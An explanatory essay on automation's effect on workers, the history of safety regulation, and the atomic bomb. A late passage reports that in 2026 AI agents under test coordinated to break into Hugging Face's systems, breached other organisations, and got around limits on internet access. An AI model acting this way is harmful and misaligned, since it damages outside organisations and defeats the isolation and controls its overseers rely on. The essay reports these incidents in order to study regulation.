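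These figures are rough. Weavers were paid by the piece, so their earnings varied widely, and those who petitioned Parliament had a reason to exaggerate their hardship. But witnesses with no sympathy for the weavers described the same decline.

### Force first, protection later

The weavers had asked Parliament for help before the Luddite movement began. In May 1808, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a Mr Rose moved for a bill to limit the fall in cotton weavers' wages. He said that both masters and workers had agreed to it, though he did not believe in a minimum wage himself. Hansard also records that Rose told the House the following February that any maximum or minimum price for labour was "totally inadmissible".

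The UK Parliament responded faster to the machine breakers. *The Frame Breaking Act* of March 1812 made deliberately destroying a stocking or lace frame punishable by death. Anyone who kept somebody else's frame at home, as many knitters did, had to tell the owner within 24 hours if it was destroyed and go before a magistrate within 48. During the debate recorded in Hansard's *Frame Work Bill*, one member had doubted whether the measure would have the desired effect. Parliament replaced the Act in December 1813, but by 1817 it had again made frame breaking punishable by death.

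In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men after a special commission at York, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*. They probably used laws other than the 1812 Act, which covered hosiery and lace, because the Yorkshire Luddites had attacked machines that finished woollen cloth. One of the hanged men, George Mellor, had murdered a mill owner.

Protection came two decades later and went to different people. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills. It limited those aged nine to thirteen to 48 hours a week and required two hours of schooling a day, according to the UK Parliament's history. Earlier Acts had no means of enforcement, but this one created factory inspectors. Parliament required owners to fence off dangerous machinery in 1844 and passed a ten-hour day for women and young people in 1847.

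None of this restored weavers' incomes. A parliamentary committee recommended a bill to relieve them, but the government met it with "a direct negative", as a member complained in Hansard in December 1837. Ministers would regulate how factories treated children, but would not set adults' wages. The weavers also had little power to change ministers' minds, since fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832 and the law had restricted workers' right to bargain together.

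### Engels' pause

National figures can show whether the weavers were an unlucky minority or an extreme case of what happened to most workers. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, estimated that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who published his account of the English working class in 1845, just as the pause was ending.

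Allen's explanation is that inventions made capital scarce. New methods needed mills, machines, housing and canals, and the country did not have enough savings to build them all at once. In his model, output depends on land, capital and "augmented" labour, which is the number of workers multiplied by an index of technology. Better technology therefore has the same effect as a sudden increase in the number of workers: there is less capital for each effective worker, so capital earns more. Because employers could not easily substitute labour for capital, capital owners' share of national income rose and wages stalled.

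The owners saved and invested part of their profits. By about mid-century the stock of capital had caught up, and wages then rose with output. When Allen removed population growth from the simulation, the pause disappeared because the country no longer had to equip so many additional workers. When he removed technical progress, there was no growth and no change in inequality.

Allen writes that wages could not have kept up with productivity, since growth required income to shift to the people who saved. That follows only if property owners did all the saving, which his model assumes. Other economic historians blame the pause in wage growth on bad luck, such as poor harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept bread expensive until 1846. Allen replies that his model reproduces the pause without any of these.

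Other scholars dispute the numbers themselves. Allen's 12 per cent comes from the economic historian Charles Feinstein. In *Pessimism Perpetuated*, Feinstein also allowed for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of city life, and found that the average working-class family's living standard improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark, the leading optimist, used a different price index and argued that workers gained more from the industrial revolution than owners did. In *Pessimism preserved*, Allen combined what he judged the best parts of both indices and got a result much closer to Feinstein's.

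In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) redid the calculation and found that output per worker rose by 39 per cent, not 46, using Allen's own method, and that wages rose by 18 per cent, not 12, using Allen's preferred price index. He also reports a newer wage series by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf.

| Britain, 1780 to 1840 | Increase |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, as Allen published it | 46% |
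| Output per worker, as Crafts corrected it | 39% |
| Real wage, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wage, with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Real wage, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wage, Clark | 46.5% |

The pessimists' wage data show a pause, though a milder one than Allen first reported. Clark's data show hardly any gap over the whole period, but Allen says that even Clark's index shows wages pausing for part of it. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the optimists' wage data.

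Crafts's second objection is about who received the gains. Suppose a mill pays a worker 10 shillings a week to make 20 yards of cloth, which sells for a shilling a yard. A new machine doubles her output to 40 yards, and competition halves the price. The mill still takes in 20 shillings and pays her 10, so her share of the income has not changed. But if the price of bread hasn't changed either, she is hardly better off. The gain has gone to the cloth's buyers, and much British cloth was sold abroad.

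Economists measuring labour's share should therefore adjust wages by the prices of what workers produce, not of what they buy. Crafts did this and found that labour's share of national income rose slightly, from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 60.2 per cent in 1860. The share going to profits also rose, but mainly at the expense of landlords. He says that economists who want a historical example of machines sharply reducing labour's share should look elsewhere.

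So it is safer to cite the industrial revolution as evidence of slow improvement in living standards than of a transfer of income from workers to owners. The dispute makes little difference to the weavers, because one large trade can lose more than half its income whether the national average rises by 12 per cent or by 46 per cent.

### When does automation lower wages?

A model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explains why machines helped the weavers at first and hurt them later. Their paper *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) treats production as a list of tasks, each done by either workers or machines. Technology can then affect the demand for labour in three ways.

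When a machine takes over a task, it displaces the people who did it. This displacement always reduces labour's share of the value produced. But the machine also lowers costs, so firms may sell more and hire people for the remaining tasks, and customers may spend what they save on other things. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. Technology can also create new tasks that people do better than machines, which brings labour back into production and raises its share.

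A little arithmetic shows when wages fall. The average wage equals labour's share multiplied by output per worker:

wage = labour's share × (output ÷ number of workers)

Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units and receive 60 per cent of the proceeds, so each earns 0.60. Automation then cuts their share to 50 per cent. The wage falls to 0.55 if automation also raises output by 10 per cent, stays at 0.60 if output rises by 20 per cent, and increases to 0.65 if output rises by 30 per cent.

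| | Output | Labour's share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60% | 0.60 |
| Automation, small gain in output | 110 | 50% | 0.55 |
| Automation, large gain in output | 130 | 50% | 0.65 |
| Small gain, plus new tasks for workers | 110 | 55% | 0.605 |

Wages fall when machines displace many workers relative to the productivity they add, and few new tasks appear. Machines that are only slightly more productive than the workers they replace are therefore a greater threat to workers than machines that are much more productive. A self-service checkout takes over a cashier's task but saves the shop little money, so it frees up little spending to create work elsewhere. A machine that halved the price of food would leave every household with more money to spend on other things.

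Acemoglu and Johnson apply this reasoning to cotton. Mechanical spinning was a brilliant technology, and displaced spinners could become weavers because weaving was still done by hand. When the power loom arrived, spinning was already mechanised. Cheaper cloth also freed little money for other purchases, because clothing was a small part of what people bought. New tasks in design, repair, maintenance and clerical work became widespread only after about 1850, with railways and heavy industry.

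Contemporaries had trouble seeing the difference. In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour, which was a fair reading of what had happened in spinning. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles* saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress persuaded him, since he had sat on a committee on poor relief and, in 1817, had rejected a correspondent's argument for the view he later adopted. They admit that nobody has pinpointed when he changed his view.

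Ricardo was concerned with the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Johnson also draw on Thompson to argue that workers may not get a share of higher productivity unless they can bargain for it. A weaver at home set his own hours and sold his cloth, while a factory worker had an overseer, and mill owners in some districts agreed not to hire anyone who had left a neighbour's mill. Pay and conditions improved later in the century, when unions could negotiate and more men could vote. But many other things changed in those decades, including the supply of capital that Allen emphasises, so it is difficult to say how much of the improvement was due to politics.

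### The telephone operators

The weavers' story depends on patchy wage records and guesses about what would have happened without the power loom. Economists can measure much more precisely what automation did to telephone operators. In the early twentieth century, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, which ran most of the network, installed mechanical switches in more than half of it so callers could dial for themselves.

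Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities that the company converted at different times. If young women's employment fell in a city just after its conversion, but not in similar cities that still had operators, automation was probably the cause. This comparison helps separate the effects of automation from those of the Great Depression, which hit every city. They used census records of the whole population to see how young women fared as they reached working age, and linked individuals' records from one census to the next to follow women who were already operators.

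Most operator jobs disappeared, yet young women who came of age afterwards were as likely to have work as earlier cohorts. Clerical and service jobs grew enough to replace the lost ones, and some were in new categories of work, as the task model would predict. But ten years later, the women who had been operators were more likely than comparable women to be in a lower-paying occupation or to have no job.

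In a brief for the Cato Institute, *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, Feigenbaum and Gross recall that people in the 1920s and 1930s feared these opportunities for young women had gone for good. That fear proved wrong for the next generation, but the women already working at the switchboards lost out. The study can therefore support either optimism or pessimism, depending on which generation a reader considers.

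The study has limits as a precedent. Many operators were young women who would soon have left work to marry, so turnover was high and fewer people had built their lives around the job than around weaving. Offices were also expanding and wanted the kind of worker the telephone company no longer needed. Because the method compares cities, it cannot detect an effect that reached all of them equally, such as lower clerical wages nationwide.

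Even so, telephone operators are a harder test of the optimists' case than the bank tellers who kept their jobs after cash machines arrived, because dialling replaced nearly everything an operator did.

### Are workers like horses?

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that machines might replace workers as they had replaced farm horses. For thousands of years people found more and more uses for horses, and even the early railways needed them to carry goods to and from the station. Then tractors and lorries arrived, and within a few decades hardly anyone in rich countries used a horse for work. Anyone who predicted in 1900 that horses would stay in demand because they had survived earlier technologies would have been wrong.

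Horses became redundant because engines could do nearly everything people wanted from a horse, and almost no new tasks appeared that a horse could do better. An owner will keep a horse only if its work is worth more than its feed and stabling, and this stopped being true once engines were cheap enough. Ricardo had seen the same possibility for people, writing in a letter of 1821 that "there would be no demand for labor" if machinery could do all the work that labour does.

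Economists sometimes offer the reassurance that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. This is true, as it was of horses, because even when machines are better at every task, they will be further ahead at some than at others, and it makes economic sense to leave the rest to people. The principle guarantees that there is some wage at which an employer would hire a person, but not that the person could live on it.

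One reply is that people, unlike horses, can own assets. If machines did all the work, somebody would still receive the income, and anyone with shares, land or a pension would get part of it. But this only helps people who have such assets. Engels described English workers as "propertyless millions" who "consume today what they earned yesterday", and on Allen's figures profits grew fastest in those decades. A hand-loom weaver might own his loom, but it was worth little once nobody would pay for his cloth.

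People, unlike horses, can also vote. The weavers petitioned for thirty years with very little result, but most of them had no vote. Citizens of a democracy could tax the owners of machines and share out the proceeds. However, they would be in a weaker position than nineteenth-century workers eventually reached, because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. Workers who could vote but not strike effectively would depend entirely on politics.

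The last reply is that people, unlike horses, can learn new work. Young women who might have become operators became typists instead. Retraining is harder in the middle of a career, as the older operators found. But over a generation the reply has held up well since the industrial revolution, because machines so far have each done a narrow range of things. A power loom, for example, could not be switched from weaving to keeping accounts.

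The comparison with horses is therefore strongest if AI can take on new tasks about as quickly as people invent them. Workers recovered from earlier waves of automation because new tasks created demand for their labour, and in that case new tasks would no longer do so. If AI remains poor at a large and changing set of tasks, it will be more like the power loom, and the questions will be how many workers it displaces, as the loom displaced handloom weavers, and what happens to them.

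### Young workers and AI

In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, Allen (2021) finds that average real wages in Britain and the United States have been roughly flat since the 1970s, although output per worker has grown. He finds the same combination in only one other period of the last four centuries, the industrial revolution. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute three decades of slower job growth in the United States to faster displacement of workers, especially in manufacturing, together with fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth. Automation was already going rather badly for many workers in these economies when AI arrived.

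Acemoglu and Johnson wrote in 2024 that there was some evidence that firms had used AI mainly to automate work. They think developers could instead design it to give people better information to solve problems and make decisions, so that electricians and nurses, for instance, could take on harder jobs. They also worry that cheap monitoring will let employers watch staff minute by minute and weaken workers' bargaining position.

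Much of the present concern is about people starting their careers, because AI can do many of the simpler tasks that firms give to beginners. Researchers usually look for an effect by comparing young people's employment in occupations where AI can do much of the work with their employment in other occupations. The telephone study shows how this comparison can mislead. In a converted city, it would have shown a collapse in the number of young women working as operators, even though the total number of young women with jobs hardly changed. To know whether young people are worse off, researchers also need to find out what those who would have taken the missing jobs are doing instead, and what they earn.

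A finding of no overall effect can hide losses in the same way. The former operators were too small a group to move national employment figures, so Feigenbaum and Gross had to follow individuals for ten years to see what happened to them. Chatbots that could do useful office work became widely available only in late 2022, so nobody can yet follow workers affected by AI for that long.

The cause will also be harder to identify. AT&T converted one city at a time, but anyone with an internet connection could use the new AI systems at once, so researchers have few places without them to use as a comparison. They have to compare occupations instead, and occupations also differ in ways unrelated to AI. Software firms, for example, hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, which would have reduced openings for young programmers even if AI had not improved.

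AI may also reverse the pattern that Feigenbaum and Gross found. AT&T's switches hurt the women already in the job, while newcomers could choose other work. A law firm that uses AI to review documents may keep its experienced lawyers and hire fewer trainees, which would hurt newcomers instead. They could look for other work, as young women did in the 1920s, but many of those women found office jobs, and office work is among the things AI does best.

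## Do governments set safety rules before harm or after it?

Governments usually regulate a dangerous technology only after it has killed people. The first fatal boiler explosion on an American steamboat was in 1816, and Congress did not pass an effective safety law until 1852. Recombinant DNA research is one exception. In 1974 biologists postponed some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, although nobody had been hurt, and federal guidelines followed within two years. People who want rules for AI now and people who want to wait for evidence of harm can each cite a precedent.

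### Steamboat boilers

A western river steamboat carried up to seven boilers, each an iron cylinder about 32 feet long with walls a quarter of an inch thick. The great majority of explosions happened at or near docks, according to Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*. The main drive shaft powered the pumps that fed water to the boilers, so the pumps stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning during stops so they could leave sooner, and as the water level fell, the exposed metal overheated and weakened.

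Engineers had not yet worked this out, but some sensible precautions were available early. In 1817 a panel advising Philadelphia's city council recommended testing boilers and fitting each with two safety valves, one of them locked to prevent the crew from tampering with it. The state legislature ignored the proposal, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826 and other states followed, but these laws covered only travel within each state. Congress had clear authority over the rivers from 1824, when the Supreme Court broke up New York's steamboat monopoly.

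The federal government was slow to use that authority. When the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour in 1824 and killed 13 people, the House discussed banning high-pressure boilers but dropped the idea. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people at Memphis in 1830, the Treasury agreed to give about $1,500 for research to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts. Its members heated test boilers and burst some of them in a quarry. According to one popular theory, water entering an overheated boiler flashed into steam and blew it apart, but the experimenters found that adding water lowered the pressure. In 1836 the institute recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties, but Congress did not act on the recommendations.

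The Senate passed a bill in January 1838, but the House would not pass it. On 25 April the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. Langlois and colleagues put the death toll at 151, while the passenger and survivor figures in *Invention & Technology* imply more than 180. The House then passed the bill, which became law in July.

The act of 1838 achieved very little. The U.S. Congress required inspectors to inspect boats "when called upon for that purpose", and their only income from the job was the $5 that the boat's owner paid for each inspection. An inspector who failed many boats would presumably get fewer calls. The act also treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because most owners had too little money to be worth suing.

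Seven steamboat explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress passed its second steamboat safety act, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. The second act corrected most of the weaknesses of the first.

| | Act of 1838 | Act of 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Chosen by local federal judges | A federal service under nine supervisors, whom the president appointed |
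| Who paid for inspections | The boat's owner | The government |
| Boiler test | No criteria | Yearly, with water at one and a half times working pressure |
| Engineers and pilots | No licence needed | Licensed by the inspectors |
| Boats that did not comply | Almost no means of stopping them | No licence or papers |

The water test was probably the most important change. An inspector fills the boiler with water and pumps up the pressure. If the metal is weak, it leaks or cracks, but it does little damage because water, unlike steam, hardly expands when the pressure is released. Inspectors could not find such weaknesses just by looking at a boiler. The locked safety valve also became compulsory, 35 years after the Philadelphia panel had recommended it. Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* describes the supervising inspectors, who gave the system a chain of command that the judges'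 appointees had lacked.

Langlois and colleagues tested whether the 1838 and 1852 acts made travel safer. Explosions per million person-miles, counting both passengers and crew, fell from about 0.08 in 1825 to less than 0.006 in 1851. Most of the improvement came before any effective regulation, as builders adopted better gauges, stronger boiler heads and a pump that kept working while the boat was docked. The 1838 act had no detectable effect. After the 1852 act, the rate was about 65 per cent lower than their model predicted from the earlier trend and other factors. When they tested for a change starting in 1848 or 1850 instead, the effect disappeared, which is some evidence that the 1852 act caused it.

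They suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules, but the effects of the two are hard to separate. The Franklin Institute printed only 500 copies of its study, and few people on the rivers read it. In 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a report summarising the study, so the findings reached people on the rivers at almost the same time as the effective law.

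### How a focusing event works

Congress passed steamboat safety laws in 1838 and 1852 although the danger per mile was falling. The historian Louis Hunter, whom Langlois and colleagues quote, thought legislators responded less to total losses than to "the shock of individual disasters", often close to home. Such focusing events change how many people pay attention to a risk, and that number may have little to do with how large the risk is.

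In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as an "elixir." It had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and had not tested the mixture on animals. The elixir killed more than 100 people that autumn, many of them children. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 did not require safety tests, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. Reformers had been trying to replace the 1906 act since 1933. In June 1938 they succeeded, and the new law required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they sold it.

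A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations in roughly 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom died in infancy. An American company applied to sell it in 1960. Under the 1938 law, the drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected, and Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept objecting that the evidence of safety was inadequate. The German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961, before the FDA had approved it. The United States had only 17 known cases, even though doctors had handed out trial samples. Congress had passed the 1938 law in response to an earlier disaster, and the law mostly prevented this one in the United States, so a rule made after one harm can also be in place before another.

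| Event | Harm | Reform already under discussion | Time from event to law | What the law required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moselle*, April 1838 | 151 or more deaths | Franklin Institute's proposals, 1836 | Under three months | Boiler inspections |
| Elixir sulfanilamide, autumn 1937 | More than 100 deaths | Drug bill, 1933 | About eight months | Proof of safety before sale |
| Thalidomide, withdrawn in Germany in November 1961 | About 10,000 children harmed | Senate hearings, from 1959 | 11 months | Proof of effectiveness and FDA approval before sale |

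In each case somebody had a proposal ready before the disaster. The disaster made opposition embarrassing, and legislators needed something to vote for quickly, so they took up the existing bill. The political scientist John Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. It tends to close when public attention moves on.

A rule passed after a disaster may not fit that disaster. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry mainly over prices, and his bill was in trouble until newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. The amendments that passed in October required companies to prove that their drugs worked. That requirement was useful, but it addressed a different problem, since thalidomide did work as a sedative. A rule can also be mistaken. The ban that the House considered after the *Aetna* explosion would have covered only high-pressure boilers, although a congressional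 report of 1832 showed that low-pressure boilers had so far injured more people.

A harm that develops slowly provides no such moment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) tells the history of American tobacco regulation. Strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on packets that smoking "may be hazardous", and the largest companies did not settle with the states until 1998. Tobacco killed far more people than boilers or thalidomide, but its victims died separately, years after their first cigarette.

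### Recombinant DNA

When biologists learned to recombine DNA in the early 1970s, they worried that a harmless bacterium might acquire genes for cancer or antibiotic resistance and escape from an ordinary city laboratory. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and colleagues published an open letter asking researchers to postpone certain experiments until the risks were better understood. Berg later wrote that laboratories had "universally observed" the pause. He was not a neutral witness, but *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, also describes considerable support for it.

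In February 1975 about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether recombinant DNA research should resume. They agreed that most of it could if laboratories matched their containment to the risk of each experiment, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned their recommendations into guidelines for the researchers it funded. NIH began to relax the guidelines at the end of the decade, after further experiments and reviews found less danger than people had feared.

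The restraint held partly because few laboratories could do the work and the researchers knew one another. Many of them also depended on public money, so an American biologist who ignored the guidelines could lose a grant. The pause was short, and everyone understood that it would end once there were rules. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) adds that the debate was about technical safety, on which experts could agree.

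Gene editing shows how much these conditions mattered. The CRISPR technique, developed by 2013, made it much easier to make heritable changes to human embryos. Scientists again called for a moratorium, but this time more people and more money were involved, and the dispute was about ethics as well as safety. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies. Other researchers had known of his plans and had not stopped him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Leading scientists still disagreed afterward about whether a moratorium was a good idea.

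Critics of Asilomar object that scientists decided a public question among themselves. Lawyers, journalists and officials attended, but nearly all the participants were life scientists. On the evening that NIH announced its guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on the experiments planned at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake", he said. A board of local citizens then met twice a week through the autumn to question the scientists and hear debates about safety. In February 1977 the city passed an ordinance that went further than the federal guidelines by requiring a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections.

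Issues in Science and Technology argues from this that self-policing is never enough, and that public involvement built the trust that let Cambridge become a centre of biotechnology. The ordinance clearly did not drive the industry away, but it may not have attracted it either, because Cambridge already had two of the world's best universities. The objection is strongest on what Asilomar left out. Its participants agreed quickly because they discussed containment and set aside how people ought to use the technology, which is the question people later failed to agree on for human embryos.

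Precautions are also hard to learn from. No serious accident with recombinant DNA occurred, but we would expect that whether the guidelines had prevented one or the experiments had been safe all along.

### Encryption

The American government also tried to act before harm by restricting encryption, but largely failed. Until the 1970s, governments were almost the only users of strong codes. Then academics, with funding from the National Science Foundation, invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared losing the ability to read them.

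According to Vermeer, the NSA first tried to stop the funding for cryptography research. It then warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that a conference on cryptography would break arms export rules. Congress held hearings on whether the agency was harassing scientists. In 1979 the NSA began to consult universities instead, and this worked for a time. The two sides agreed that some research deserved a security review, and they agreed on limits to that review.

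That agreement did not last. For two decades the government classed encryption products as munitions, and companies could generally sell strong ones abroad only if they arranged for a spare key that the authorities could use. Meanwhile banks, hospitals and online shops came to need encryption, and software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. In 1996 the National Academies reported that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. After court challenges on free-speech grounds, the government removed most of the controls within a few years.

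The controls probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but determined users could still get it, and they were the people the NSA worried about most. The controls also led companies to build deliberately weak "export-grade" codes into their products, and these remained in some systems long after the rules had gone. In 2023, researchers were still finding related security holes in radios used by emergency services.

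Biologists had agreed that the risk was real, and an inspector could find the cultures they worked with. The people who had to obey the encryption controls had stopped supporting them, and the controls applied to mathematics and software, which anyone could copy. In protecting national security, the government also came to harm an industry on which the country increasingly depended.

### What RAND and California conclude for AI

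Vermeer compares these two technologies with nuclear technology and the internet. He chose the four because influential people had already proposed them as models for AI. He identifies features of each that affect how governments can control it.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Military as well as civilian uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
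| Difficult to enter the field | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that can be controlled | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

He thinks parts of the nuclear system may suit AI if it proves very dangerous, takes a lot of resources to build and depends on equipment that governments can monitor. If the risks are small, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies that set standards, as they did with the internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, he recommends the biologists' approach of shared norms and close cooperation between researchers and governments. He warns against copying the encryption controls.

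The last recommendation is the least well supported. Vermeer notes that genetic engineering nearly always involves physical material and that its researchers agreed about the risks, while AI researchers do not. Someone who has downloaded a model doesn't need cell cultures or a grant. The same system can also move from one of his scenarios to another, since a model that took enormous resources to train needs far fewer to run once its weights are public.

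Governor Gavin Newsom requested the California report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models. In it, Bommasani and colleagues use the history of the tobacco and energy industries to argue that governments need to check what companies say about their own products. Tobacco companies publicly emphasised doubt about the harm of smoking, though their private research had confirmed it. Exxon's scientists projected global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, but the company publicly called such projections speculative. The report therefore recommends that states "trust but verify", through published safety information, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

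The tobacco case supports this better than the energy case. Exxon's results agreed with independent academic research, so governments could have learned much the same from published science. Disclosure might have made denial harder, but it is unclear how much sooner anyone would have acted. The report says it does not assume that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. It also points out that people can reduce their own risk by wearing a seat belt or not smoking, but cannot opt out of AI's effects on society.

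The two studies disagree about the internet. Vermeer considers its early development a possible best case, in which the government paid for research and then left engineers free to experiment. Bommasani and colleagues see a missed opportunity. The first networks served a small community whose members trusted one another, and the designers made little provision for security. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant only to count the machines online. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of those machines within a day. By the time the internet was commercial, its basic design was very hard to change.

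Both readings are reasonable, because the openness that encouraged invention also left the network insecure. Vermeer connects the problem with the Collingridge dilemma: people can easily change a new technology before they know what harm it will do, but by the time they know, it is hard to change. Governments that make rules before harm therefore risk getting them wrong, as happened with the encryption controls, while those that wait may be too late to alter the design. The California report's proposal for incident reports is an attempt to avoid this choice, since regulators could learn from small failures before a large one happens.

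### Which route is AI on?

For AI, the warnings came first. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful systems. Vermeer writes that people "promptly ignored" it, including many who had signed it. The Berg letter had asked a small field to postpone particular experiments, and its authors stopped their own. The 2023 letter addressed competing companies, whose researchers did not agree on what the danger was. Vermeer thought the outcome might be different after an incident that made the public "starkly aware" of catastrophic risks.

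Several incidents occurred in the summer of 2026, though none on that scale. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency).

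The laboratories then paused some of their work. OpenAI (2026) writes in *Path to Astra* that it stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It announced a broader pause in September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. In an essay published that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its speed. He committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

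These steps resemble the Berg letter in that developers themselves raised the alarm, and only a few companies can build the most advanced systems. But the biologists stopped before an accident, and they all stopped the same experiments. OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked another company. Its competitors were free to continue, and it will decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume. No public funder backs the pause as NIH backed the guidelines. A company that waits may also lose customers and investors to a competitor that doesn't, whereas a biologist in 1974 mainly risked losing credit for a discovery.

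The break-ins have been weaker focusing events than the *Moselle* or the elixir because they caused no reported deaths and are hard to picture. The most prominent federal response has been an accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

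Steamboat inspection failed when the owner paid the inspector, when there was no set test, and when a boat could sail without passing. If AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as the steamboat inspectors had in 1838. Audits also require agreed tests, and Bommasani and colleagues describe the methods for evaluating AI models as ad hoc and not yet rigorous. Even a good audit will have little effect unless somebody can keep a failing model off the market, and the accord does not allow that.

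States have gone further than the federal government. In June 2025, according to the California report, Illinois and New York were considering bills to make developers publish safety plans and undergo a yearly outside audit. New York has since enacted the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. If a worse incident occurs, legislators elsewhere will probably turn to bills like the ones in Illinois and New York, as Congress turned to the drug bill of 1933.

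## How did governments respond to the atomic bomb?

American scientists tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. Eleven months later the United States offered to hand the technology to an international body, and by the end of 1946 the offer had failed. Over the next 25 years, states reached agreements one at a time, each requiring much less of them than the American proposal would have.

### How sudden was the bomb?

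Engineers compare explosives by the mass of TNT that would produce an equal blast. Over about a thousand years, inventors increased the blast from a kilogram of explosive from the equivalent of roughly half a kilogram of TNT to two kilograms. The Nagasaki bomb produced the equivalent of about 4,500 kilograms of TNT for each kilogram of its weight, including the casing and machinery.

*Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures this jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. In round figures, two doublings in a thousand years means one every 500 years, so going from 2 to 4,500, which takes about eleven doublings, would have taken some 5,500 years. With fuller data, AI Impacts gets about 7,000 years, and still more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the trend. Progress stayed fast afterwards.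 According to Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, the best explosive of 1960 was 5 million times as potent as TNT, so potency had doubled about every eighteen months since the war.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 37 trends, including one in explosives. It counts ten events that clearly put a technology more than a century ahead of its trend, and five that put it between ten and a hundred years ahead. Another 48 broke with trends too short or erratic for the break to mean much. Because the researchers searched for jumps and offered bounties for examples, the ten events do not give a base rate for sudden jumps. Grace also warns that much of the data is unreliable, though she would be surprised if the list of clear jumps gained or lost more than three entries.

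Several of the other large jumps had little effect. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858 about five times as heavy as any before it, never filled its holds. Germany's Paris Gun of 1918 threw shells 25 miles into the air, compared with a previous record of about one mile, but it could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. By contrast, Grace found no clear jump from the printing press, the cotton gin or penicillin on the measures she tried. A jump in one measurement is therefore a poor guide to how much a government will have to do in response.

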